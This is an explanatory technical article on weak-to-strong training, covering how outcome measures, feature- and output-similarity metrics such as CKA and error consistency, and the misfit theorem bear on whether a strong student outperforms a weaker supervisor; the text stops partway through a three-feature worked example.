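# How similarity between a weak supervisor and a strong student affects weak-to-strong gains

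## Weak-to-strong training and the ways its gain is scored

In weak-to-strong training, a strong machine learning model (the student) learns a task from labels produced by a weaker model (the supervisor). Both models are pretrained, meaning they have already been trained on a large body of general data, such as text from the web. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training that fits a pretrained model to one task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. It ordinarily uses examples with correct answers, called true labels. In weak-to-strong training, the student is fine-tuned only on the supervisor's labels, some of which are wrong, but it still often ends up more accurate than the supervisor.

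Weak-to-strong training comes from AI safety research. People may have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check, and researchers can study a version of that problem by having a small model supervise a large one and scoring the results.

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would copy the mistakes too, and would be exactly as accurate. To do better, the student has to disagree with the supervisor, mostly where the supervisor is wrong. Similarity between the two models may therefore affect the gain, because the student may reproduce the supervisor's mistakes more easily if both learn the task from the same cues in the data than if they rely on different ones. But a supervisor can also differ from the student by being much worse at the task, and that kind of difference may not help.

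### The procedure

In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure that later studies follow. Their largest group of experiments used 22 public language datasets on topics such as sentiment, commonsense reasoning and ethics. They turned each dataset into a yes-or-no task (a multiple-choice question becomes several question-and-answer pairs, each right or wrong) and balanced the two classes so that guessing scores 50%.

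Burns and colleagues then split each dataset in half. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on the first half with true labels, then used it to label the second half. These labels were soft, meaning they gave a probability for each class, such as 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no, where a hard label would give only yes. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the second half with these labels for at most two passes over the data. They chose when to stop by the student's agreement with the supervisor on held-out examples, so this choice used no true labels either.

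Finally, they fine-tuned the same large model on true labels to get the ceiling model, whose accuracy estimates how well the student could do under a perfect supervisor. All accuracies are measured against true labels on a separate test set.

On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student trained by a supervisor of roughly GPT-2's ability typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. The figure rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

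By 2026 the best scores on some tasks were far higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that methods devised by AI agents recovered 97% of the gap on a chat-preference task, compared with 23% for the best earlier method the researchers tuned by hand. But according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best of the new methods recovered 47% on coding, and a trial on the larger model Claude Sonnet 4 brought no statistically significant gain.

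### Features, linear heads and full fine-tuning

A pretrained network turns each input $x$ into a long list of numbers, $h(x)$, before it produces any output. This list is the model's representation of the input, and its entries are features. In a large language model, the list has thousands of entries, few of which correspond to anything with a name. In a simplified example, one entry rises with the number of angry words in a review and another with the review's length.

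The head is the small final piece that turns features into an answer. A linear head takes a weighted sum,

$$f(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b,$$

and for a yes-or-no task answers yes when the sum is above zero. To train a linear head on frozen features is to leave the network as pretraining left it and adjust only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The student can then produce only those answers that some weighted sum of its existing features yields. If part of the supervisor's labelling depends on a quantity that no combination of the student's features tracks, no choice of $w$ will reproduce that part.

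Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network, so both $h$ and the head change. In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues replaced the language model's last layer with a two-output linear head and trained the whole network. On a subset of their language tasks, training a linear head on frozen features with true labels gave an average accuracy of 72%, while full fine-tuning with true labels gave 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on the supervisor's labels and then trained only a new linear head with true labels, accuracy was 78%. Fine-tuning on even faulty labels had adapted the features to the task enough to close 60% of the gap between the two methods.

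Theory mostly studies the frozen case, because the functions the student can learn can then be specified exactly. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives the supervisor and the student fixed representations, $h_w$ and $h_s$, and models the student's fine-tuning as choosing a simple function on top of $h_s$. It attributes the main difference between a weak and a strong model to the quality of these representations. For example, a weighted sum of the features in $h_s$ may be enough for a task that no simple function of $h_w$ can closely approximate.

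Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, also analyse linear heads, and they give a reason why the results might carry over to full fine-tuning. Their argument holds only if fine-tuning moves every weight so slightly that the model's output changes almost in proportion to the movement. Training the whole network then amounts to fitting a linear head on a different and much longer feature vector. Each entry in that vector is the rate at which the output changes with one of the adjustable weights. "Features" here therefore means these rates rather than final-layer activations, and two models with similar activations could still differ in them.

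### Four outcome measures

Studies of similarity differ in how they score the weak-to-strong gain. Let $b$ be the student's accuracy before weak-to-strong training, $f$ its accuracy afterwards, $s$ the supervisor's accuracy and $c$ the ceiling model's.

The final error is $1-f$, the share of test examples that the trained student gets wrong. It matters most to anyone who wants to use the finished model. Dong and colleagues derive its size, though they measure it as a squared error.

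The gain over the supervisor is $f-s$, which equals the supervisor's error minus the student's. Charikar and colleagues prove their main result about this difference. From here on, "gain" alone refers to this difference.

The gain over the student's start is $f-b$. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) uses this measure in experiments on 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. On average, the students began at 75.1%. The supervisors scored 4.1 points above that starting point, the trained students 7.4 points and the ceiling models 11.2 points. The average gain over the supervisor is therefore 3.3 points, less than half of the gain over the start.

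The last measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{f-s}{c-s}.$$

The performance gap recovered is 0 when the student performs only as well as the supervisor and 1 when it performs as well as the ceiling model. It falls below 0 if the student does worse than the supervisor. It can also exceed 1, because the ceiling model makes mistakes too, and the supervisor may be right on some of the examples that the ceiling model gets wrong.

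Theorems about weak-to-strong training mostly concern squared error, the average of the squared difference between a numerical prediction and the truth, while experiments on language models mostly report accuracy. A student can improve on one measure without improving on the other. If the student's probability for a correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the squared error on that example falls from 0.16 to 0.04, but the accuracy does not change because the answer was already right.

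### How the measures disagree

A hypothetical student scores 72% before training, and its ceiling model scores 82%. Supervisor X scores 70%, slightly worse than the untrained student, and training on its labels brings the student to 76%. The final error is 24%, the gain over the supervisor is 6 points, the gain over the student's starting score is 4 points, and the PGR is 6/12, or 0.50. Two other supervisors, Y and Z, are available for the same student and task.

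| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student after training | Final error | Gain over the supervisor | Gain over the student's start | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 76% | 24% | 6 points | 4 points | 0.50 |
| Y | 76% | 78% | 22% | 2 points | 6 points | 0.33 |
| Z | 78% | 81% | 19% | 3 points | 9 points | 0.75 |

Y has a lower final error than X and a larger gain over the start, but X has a larger gain over the supervisor and a higher PGR. Z does better than X on every measure except the gain over the supervisor, which is twice as large for X. Z is the right choice for someone who wants the best finished model, and X is the right choice for a researcher who wants to know where a student most exceeds its supervisor.

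With the student and the task fixed, $b$ and $c$ are constants, so the final error and the gain over the start always rank supervisors in the same order. The gain over the supervisor and the PGR also depend on $s$, and for a given final accuracy below the ceiling, both are larger when the supervisor is worse. This can mislead any study of similarity. If the supervisors least like a strong student also tend to be the least accurate, which would be unsurprising because strong models make fewer mistakes, dissimilar supervisors could show large gains merely because their own accuracy is low.

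Training can make a student worse even when its gain over the supervisor is positive. If supervisor X had brought the student to 71%, the gain would be 1 point and the PGR about 0.08, although the student started at 72%. A student can also improve and still have a negative PGR, as when it starts at 60% under a 70% supervisor and rises 8 points to 68%.

Another weakness of PGR is that it becomes noisy when the supervisor is nearly as accurate as the ceiling model. If the supervisor scores 80% and the ceiling model 82%, a one-point difference in the student's test accuracy changes PGR by 0.5. On a test set of a few hundred examples, a one-point difference is well within chance variation.

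None of the four measures shows whether using a weak supervisor was worthwhile, since anyone with true labels for training the supervisor could have fine-tuned the strong model on them directly. Dong and colleagues therefore also compare the trained student with a strong model fine-tuned on the supervisor's small set of true labels, using what they call the outperforming ratio. This comparison helps decide whether to use weak-to-strong training at all. It is less useful for choosing a supervisor, because when the task, student and labelled set are fixed, the directly trained model is the same for every supervisor.

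### The question

One way to test the effect of similarity is to keep the student and the task fixed and replace the supervisor with one that is less similar to the student. The test checks whether the student's final error falls and whether three scores rise: its gain over the supervisor, its gain over its own starting performance, and the performance gap recovered (PGR).

If the old and new supervisors are equally accurate, these reduce to one question. $b$, $s$ and $c$ are then constant, so each of the four measures improves exactly when $f$ rises. Any difference in the outcome must come from something about the supervisors other than their accuracy, such as which examples they get wrong or how confident they are. This is the cleanest test of whether similarity matters, but it is difficult to arrange because real pretrained models rarely come in matched pairs.

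If the supervisors differ in accuracy, a larger gain doesn't necessarily mean a better student. For example, a less similar supervisor might be 5 points less accurate than a more similar one, while its student is only 2 points less accurate. The gain is then 3 points larger, but the final model is worse. Anyone claiming that dissimilarity helps therefore needs to specify the measure.

Comparisons across tasks are even less controlled, because $b$ and $c$ also vary. On an easy task where the student starts at 90% and the ceiling is 95%, it can gain about 5 points; on a harder task where it starts at 55% and the ceiling is 85%, it can gain about 30. If two models agree more on easy tasks, similarity will correlate with small gains over the start whether or not it causes them. How well a study can guard against this depends partly on whether it measures the similarity of the models' features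 or of their answers.

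## Measuring how alike two models are

Two models can be similar in their internal features on the same inputs (representational similarity) or in their outputs, especially their mistakes (functional similarity). Either can be high while the other is low. Models with nearly the same features may give different answers because their heads weight those features differently, and models that rely on different features may still make the same mistakes.

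Research on weak-to-strong training uses both kinds of measure. Dong and colleagues reason about features, whereas *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compares outputs. A result about one kind of similarity applies to the other only as far as the measures agree. Anyone who wants to predict the gain has to measure similarity before the student trains on the supervisor's labels, because that training makes the two models more alike by teaching the student to imitate the supervisor.

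### Comparing features

To compare features, a researcher runs both models on the same $n$ inputs and records the supervisor's features in a table $H_w$ and the student's in a table $H_s$. Each table has one row per input and one column per feature. The researcher then subtracts each column's mean. Comparing the tables entry by entry would be meaningless because they usually have different numbers of columns, and columns in the same position have no particular relation to each other.

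Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, get round this by comparing inputs instead of features. Within each model they take the dot product of every pair of rows, which is large when the model represents two inputs alike. The result is one $n \times n$ table per model, whatever the number of features. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between these two tables when each is read as one long vector. An equivalent formula works directly on the features:

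$$\text{CKA}(H_w,H_s)=\frac{\lVert H_s^\top H_w\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_w^\top H_w\rVert_F\,\lVert H_s^\top H_s\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 0 when no feature of one model correlates with any feature of the other. It is 1 when the two models arrange the inputs identically, apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale.

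Principal angles start from what a linear head can do. On the $n$ inputs, a head can produce any weighted sum of the columns in its model's table, and these possible output patterns form a subspace. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a pattern from the supervisor's subspace and one from the student's. Each further angle is the smallest that remains among patterns at right angles to those already chosen. If $Q_w$ and $Q_s$ are tables whose columns are uncorrelated, have unit length and span the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $Q_s^\top Q_w$. Their mean square is

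$$\frac{\lVert Q_s^\top Q_w\rVert_F^2}{\min(d_w,d_s)},$$

where $d_w$ and $d_s$ are the dimensions of the two subspaces. A cosine of 1 means that both heads can produce the pattern. Dong and colleagues use the sum of the squared cosines, rather than the mean, as their measure of overlap.

CKA and principal angles can give very different results, because CKA gives more weight to features that vary more. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be uncorrelated features with equal variance. If the supervisor computes $a$ and $b$ while the student computes $a$ and $10b$, their linear heads can produce the same patterns and the cosines of both principal angles are 1, but CKA is only 0.71. If the supervisor computes $10a$ and $b$ while the student computes $10a$ and $c$, CKA is 0.9999, but one of the two cosines is 0 and the student's linear head can't learn a task that depends on $b$.

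For a linear head with unlimited training, principal angles are therefore the better guide to what the student can copy. But scale can also matter, as Kornblith and colleagues explain, because gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains most networks, fits high-variance directions first. When training stops early, the result depends on how strongly each feature varies. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained their students for at most two passes over the data, so a feature that varies only slightly may contribute little.

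Both measures also need many inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any index unaffected by invertible linear changes to the features becomes useless once a model has as many independent features as there are inputs. A linear head can then produce any pattern on those inputs, so every cosine is 1. CKA remains usable in principle, but its ordinary estimate is too high. For two unrelated sets of $p$ random features on $n$ inputs, it is roughly $p/(n+p)$. With 4,000 features, that is about 0.8 for 1,000 inputs and about 0.04 for 100,000. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists an unbiased version among the variants of CKA designed to make it more robust or fit special settings.

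### Direction and the three kinds of features

CKA is symmetric, so swapping the two models leaves the score unchanged. But the models have different roles in weak-to-strong training, so swapping them can matter a great deal. Suppose the supervisor has only feature $a$ and the student has $a$, $b$ and $c$. The numerator of CKA is 1, the supervisor's term in the denominator is 1 and the student's is $\sqrt{3}$, so CKA is $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58. If the supervisor has all three features and the student has only $a$, CKA is still 0.58.

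A directed measure separates the two cases. Kornblith and colleagues describe one based on linear regression, which is the share of variance in one model's features that the best weighted sums of the other's can explain:

$$R^2(s\to w)=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert H_w-H_sB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_w\rVert_F^2}.$$

This is the share of the supervisor's variation that the student's features can reproduce, and $R^2(w\to s)$ is the reverse.

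| Supervisor's features | Student's features | Linear CKA | Mean squared cosine | $R^2(s\to w)$ | $R^2(w\to s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a, b, c$ | 0.58 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| $a, b, c$ | $a$ | 0.58 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

The mean squared cosine is 1 in both rows because the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one. It does not show that either model has extra dimensions.

The example contains three kinds of features. Shared features are directions of variation in the data that both models can use through a linear head, such as $a$ in either row. The features $b$ and $c$ are student-only in the first row and supervisor-only in the second. In the first row, the student can reproduce any labelling that the supervisor's head produces, including its mistakes, and can also use $b$ and $c$. In the second row, the supervisor's labels may vary with $b$ and $c$, and the student's linear head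 cannot reproduce that part of the labelling, whether it is right or wrong.

A weaker model can have features that a stronger one lacks, because a model can be strong at a task without having every feature. Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's brand from a photograph. The strong model might rely on the logo, which is simple, and the weak model on the car's design, which is complex. Either is enough to identify the brand, and errors that come from misjudging the design are almost unrelated to the logo.

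Real features seldom fall cleanly into one kind, so the three kinds are better understood as parts of the variance than as lists of named cues. If the student's weighted sum that best matches a supervisor's feature has a correlation of 0.5 with it, the student can reproduce a quarter (0.5 squared) of that feature's variance. The remaining three quarters are supervisor-only.

Such one-sided relations are common in trained networks. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) report 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers. They used stitching, which trains a small connecting layer to feed one model's features into another model's head, and compared the resulting accuracy with what the second model achieves on its own features. Many pairs worked about equally well in both directions, but in many others stitching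 succeeded one way and failed the other. They recommend computing both directions and taking the lower score. For weak-to-strong training it is better to keep both scores, because the lower $R^2$ is 0.33 in both rows of the table and so doesn't distinguish them.

### Comparing outputs

The simplest functional measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two models give the same answer. It rises with accuracy even if the models have nothing else in common. On a yes-or-no task, two models whose errors are independent agree on 52% of items if each is 60% accurate, and on 82% if each is 90% accurate.

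Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with error consistency. They first count the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$. They then work out the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),\qquad \kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

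For two models that are each 90% accurate, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.81+0.01=0.82$. On 1,000 items each model makes 100 mistakes, and independent models would share about 10 of them. If they share 55 instead, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.91 and error consistency is 0.5. A score of 0 means the models' mistakes overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative score means they overlap less.

Even with the correction, the score still depends on accuracy. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that models with very different accuracies cannot have a high error consistency. This matters for weak-to-strong training, where the supervisor is usually the less accurate model. If the supervisor scores 70% and the student 90%, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 80% of items, which limits error consistency to 0.41. With a supervisor at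 60%, the limit is 0.29. In a study that compares supervisors of unequal accuracy, the least accurate ones may therefore score as the least similar to the student, even if every supervisor makes all the mistakes that the student makes.

Error consistency is symmetric, like CKA, but reporting the two models' accuracies alongside it lets readers calculate how often each model is right where the other is wrong. For the pair with a 70% accurate supervisor and a 90% accurate student, a score of 0.41 means that the supervisor is wrong on every item the student gets wrong. A score of 0 means that, in every 100 items, the supervisor is right on 7 of the 10 the student gets wrong.

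Klein and colleagues prove that if two models are equally accurate, and one copies the other's response on a random share of items and answers the rest independently, their error consistency equals the share copied. In their simulations with a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and wider when accuracy was close to perfect. Experiments on that scale cannot reliably rank supervisors whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

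Error consistency also discards information about the answers themselves. On a question with four options, two models that choose different wrong options count as agreeing, because both are wrong. And a model that gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to yes and no counts as differing completely from one that gives 0.49 and 0.51. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces, addresses both problems. It keeps the form of error consistency but computes the two terms from the models' probabilities. The observed term is

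$$c^p_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o\in O(x)}p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x),$$

where $D$ is the set of items, $O(x)$ is the set of options for item $x$ and $p_1(o\mid x)$ is the probability that the first model gives to option $o$. This is the rate at which the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. Two models that favour different wrong options therefore get little credit for agreement.

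The chance term uses $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. It imagines independent models that spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options:

$$c^p_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1},\qquad \text{CAPA}=\frac{c^p_{\text{obs}}-c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

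CAPA lies strictly between −1 and 1 as long as the models never give an option a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Yes-or-no tasks have only one wrong answer, so on them CAPA differs from error consistency only because it uses the models' probabilities. The difference can still be large. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* gives an example with two items, where the first option is correct only on the first item. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models are right on the first item and wrong on the second, so error consistency is 1. CAPA's observed term is 0.61 and its chance term is about 0.51, which gives a CAPA of 0.21.

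Low confidence can thus make two models look different even when they are the same. If a model puts 0.8 on whichever answer it prefers and is right on 70% of yes-or-no items, its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is only 0.32. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* treats this sensitivity as desirable because confident agreement counts for more than hesitant agreement. But two supervisors that make the same mistakes can then have different CAPA with the same student because one is less confident.

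### What each measure requires

| Measure | Compares | Symmetric or directed | Access to the models | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Features | Symmetric | Internal features | Not needed |
| Principal angles | Features | Symmetric | Internal features | Not needed |
| Linear-regression $R^2$ | Features | Directed | Internal features | Not needed |
| Raw agreement | Answers | Symmetric | Answers only | Not needed |
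| Error consistency | Which answers are right | Symmetric | Answers only | Needed |
| CAPA | Answer probabilities | Symmetric | Probabilities, or answers alone in a cruder form | Needed for the chance term |

Getting a model's internal features usually requires having its weights. The output measures also work for commercial models available only through an online service.

The need for labels is a problem because weak-to-strong training is meant for tasks where true labels are scarce. The problem is smaller on yes-or-no tasks, because two models that give the same answer must both be right or both be wrong. Unlabelled items are therefore enough to measure the observed part of error consistency. Labels are needed only to estimate the two models' accuracies, and a modest labelled sample may be enough. That sample should not include the supervisor's training examples, because the supervisor's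 accuracy on them would look too high.

### How well features and outputs agree

Models with the same outputs need not have similar features. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for a two-layer linear network, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, whose features are $W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ can rotate and stretch the features without changing any output. They used this freedom to choose weights that solve a task about a hierarchy of items while the items' features, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant.

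Such a change can alter CKA but not the principal angles, because a linear head can undo $Q$. However, the network can also compute task-irrelevant features and cancel them at the output, which changes the subspace as well. Braun and colleagues show that neither low error on new data nor robustness to input noise constrains which features a network computes, though robustness to weight noise does. A student and a supervisor that make the same mistakes may therefore have many supervisor-only and student-only features.

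Almudévar and Ortega find a dependable link in the opposite direction, but they define functional similarity by stitching instead of by the models' own mistakes. As the share of variance that two layers could explain in each other approached 1, so did the chance that stitching preserved more than 95% of accuracy. Stitching often succeeded when that share was low, too. This result concerns what a head could extract from the features, so it doesn't guarantee that two separately trained heads will give the same answers.

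Almudévar and Ortega also show that functional similarity depends on how fine-grained the task is. Using the same image classifiers, they compared stitching on 100 narrow classes and on the 20 broader classes that contain them. With rare exceptions, the models looked at least as similar on the broad classes. Some of the variation in similarity across tasks may therefore reflect how much detail each task requires, even when the features are unchanged.

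How closely a feature measure tracks differences in the models' outputs varies by field. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 feature measures on graph, language and image models in *ReSi*. In one test, they trained ten models that differed only in their random seed and checked whether pairs with less similar features also gave more different output probabilities. On one selected model and dataset per field, the rank correlation for CKA was 0.58 for graphs, 0.48 for language and 0.30 for images, where 1 would be perfect. For the language model, CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06.

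In the language example, where BERT, an older language model, classified film reviews, linear-regression $R^2$ had a correlation of only 0.02 with output differences. So the measure that best matches the roles of supervisor and student in theory was nearly useless there for predicting which models would answer differently. Principal angles and $R^2$ describe everything a linear head could use, and most of that may be irrelevant to the task.

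Another test by Klabunde and colleagues is closer to the weak-to-strong question. They added artificial cues to the training data that revealed the correct label with varying reliability, so some models came to depend on the cues and others did not. They then tested whether each measure could separate these groups. CKA separated them perfectly in the graph and image examples, scoring 1.00, but scored 0.38 on BERT, where the best measures reached 0.64. CKA may therefore fail to detect that two language models rely on different cues.

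Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, and no measure did best everywhere. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) also finds that measures often give conflicting results about which models correspond. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tries new measures on the same benchmark, calls their performance "very task-dependent". A weak-to-strong result that holds under CKA alone should therefore count for less than one that holds under several measures.

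CKA also tends to separate models by architecture (how their layers are built and connected). In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks trained on the same tasks clustered by architecture under CKA. CKA can therefore underestimate the similarity of layers of different types, according to *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023). Models' outputs can depend much less on architecture. Among the 16 standard image classifiers that Geirhos and colleagues compared, the highest error consistency, 0.79, was between two models from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18.

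Supervisors and students often differ in architecture as well as size, so a low CKA between them may partly reflect those differences. Two studies that compare models offer little help in estimating how much. The output tests in *ReSi*, by Klabunde and colleagues, use models that differ only in their seed, and Almudévar and Ortega compare image models only with others of the same broad type. Neither study compares a small language model with a large one.

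## Supervisor errors that the student's features cannot reproduce

Researchers can test whether similarity matters by varying how easily the student can copy the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, and measuring the student's accuracy. Burns and colleagues ran several such experiments.

### Errors that are easy or impossible to copy

The simplest experiment used SciQ, a collection of science questions. Burns and colleagues ran a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on the questions and kept its features. Every supervisor and student was a linear head on these same features. A supervisor could use only the first $k$ features, while the student could use them all. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by copying its weights and setting the rest to zero.

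Each supervisor was trained on 10,000 examples with true labels and then gave hard labels to another 13,000 examples for the student. The students did little better than their supervisors. On test data, they agreed with their supervisors on many more items than the supervisors got right, so they had also learned the supervisors' mistakes. Each student had all of its supervisor's features as well as some of its own, but nothing in the labels favored using the additional features.

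For comparison, Burns and colleagues flipped some of the true labels at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. No feature predicts which of these labels are wrong, and students trained on them became much more accurate than the labels, because random flips average out. Suppose yes is coded as 1 and no as −1, and a random 30% of the labels are wrong. The average label is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 among items whose true answer is yes and −0.4 among the others, so a head that fits these averages gives the right answer every time.

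They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student did not learn the flips, which it could not predict, and recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before them. It still reproduced the supervisor's original, predictable errors.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, found a similar tolerance for added errors in GPT-2-family language models. They trained students to pick the less harmful of two chatbot replies, after reversing the supervisor's preference on part of the training data. With 30% of the labels reversed, at most about 70% could be correct. Students trained with the ordinary loss still reached 82%, 91% and 92% accuracy for three pairs of models, though each figure comes from a single run.

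Real supervisors make errors that are neither random nor perfectly reproducible. To study cases in between, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for the same language tasks, each with as many errors as a real supervisor's labels. The errors were either random or placed on the longest examples, the shortest examples, those on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right most confidently. The PGR and the students' final accuracy varied widely between these sets. Students started to copy errors on the longest examples, an easy pattern to learn, much sooner than they copied a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

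In the most direct test, Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor, student and labels the same and only made the labels easier to predict. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student for its own. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term added to the training objective. The added sentence in effect turned the supervisor's labels into a shared feature. This is an extreme case, because two ordinary pretrained models never share a feature that matches the labels so exactly, but it shows that a student with much better features of its own can lose nearly all its gain when the labels are this easy to copy.

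### Agreement between trained students and their supervisors

In ordinary weak-to-strong training, the researcher doesn't control how easy the supervisor's errors are to copy, but can measure how often the trained student gives the supervisor's answer. On a yes-or-no task, each disagreement either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so the gain in accuracy is the share of corrections minus the share of new mistakes. If a student corrects the supervisor on 15% of items and introduces mistakes on 5%, it disagrees on 20% and gains 10 percentage points. A student that disagrees just as often, but mostly where the supervisor is right, is less accurate than the supervisor.

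Burns and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, the student's agreement with its supervisor was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. That can only happen if the student copies some of the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistake on at least 10%.

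Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even without early stopping. This is surprising, since a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. One possible explanation is that a larger model's features differ more from the supervisor's, which makes the supervisor's mistakes harder to learn. But a larger model may also have better features for the task, and so learn the correct pattern before the mistakes. The experiment did not measure the models' features, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

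How much the student copies the supervisor also depends on how long it trains. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the chat-preference task often rose and then fell well before the end of one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point, which can only be identified with true labels, raised PGR by about 5 points on that task. On the language tasks, stopping there gave a PGR 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than with the usual stopping rule, which relies on agreement with the supervisor. The confidence term also reduced copying, mainly on items where the supervisor was wrong. With this term, the student matched the true labels more often than the labels it had trained on in a handful of settings.

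Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning would lead the student to imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. This assumes that the student can represent everything the supervisor does. A student that trains only a linear head on frozen features may not be able to, in which case it cannot reproduce some of the supervisor's labels however much data it sees.

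### The misfit theorem

Charikar and colleagues analyze the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot reproduce. Let $y^*(x)$ be the true value for input $x$, $y_w(x)$ the supervisor's prediction, $y_s(x)$ the trained student's prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all inputs. Let $V$ be the set of functions that the student's features and head together allow. Training selects the function in $V$ with the smallest squared error against the supervisor's labels.

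The theorem needs two assumptions about the student. The first is that $V$ contains the truth, $y^*$, so that some setting of the head would solve the task perfectly. The other is that $V$ is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(y_s-y^*)^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}(y_w-y^*)^2-\mathbb{E}(y_s-y_w)^2.$$

The left side is the student's error. The right side is the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the trained student's error against the supervisor's labels on fresh data. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit. The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor's features, training or accuracy.

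The proof treats training as a projection, because the student is the closest point in $V$ to the supervisor. Take a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and move the student a little way towards the truth, to $y_s+t(y^*-y_s)$. This is a weighted average of two functions in $V$, so it is in $V$ too, and it can't be closer to the supervisor than $y_s$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(y_s+t(y^*-y_s)-y_w\big)^2\ge\mathbb{E}(y_s-y_w)^2.$$

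Expanding the left side and cancelling the common term leaves

$$t^2\,\mathbb{E}(y^*-y_s)^2+2t\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y^*-y_s)(y_s-y_w)\big]\ge 0.$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting it shrink to zero removes the first term, so the average in square brackets can't be negative. That average is also the cross term in the supervisor's error:

$$\mathbb{E}(y^*-y_w)^2=\mathbb{E}(y^*-y_s)^2+\mathbb{E}(y_s-y_w)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y^*-y_s)(y_s-y_w)\big].$$

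Dropping a term that is zero or positive turns this equation into the theorem.

For a linear head, the inequality becomes an equality. The head can use any weights, so it can also move away from the truth, and the argument works for negative $t$ as well. Dividing by a negative $t$ reverses the inequality, so the cross term can't be positive either and must be zero. The truth, the student and the supervisor therefore form a triangle with a right angle at the student, and the gain equals the misfit.

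This explains the SciQ result, at least for squared error. A student whose features include all of the supervisor's can reproduce the supervisor's labels. With enough data, the misfit is therefore zero, and so is the gain, no matter how good the student's other features are.

### An example with three features

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1. The true value is $2a+b$. The student has features $a$ and $b$, so it could represent the truth exactly. The supervisor has $a$ and $c$, and its output is $1.5a+0.5c$. Because the features are uncorrelated, each model's mean squared error is the sum of the squared differences between its weights and the true weights.

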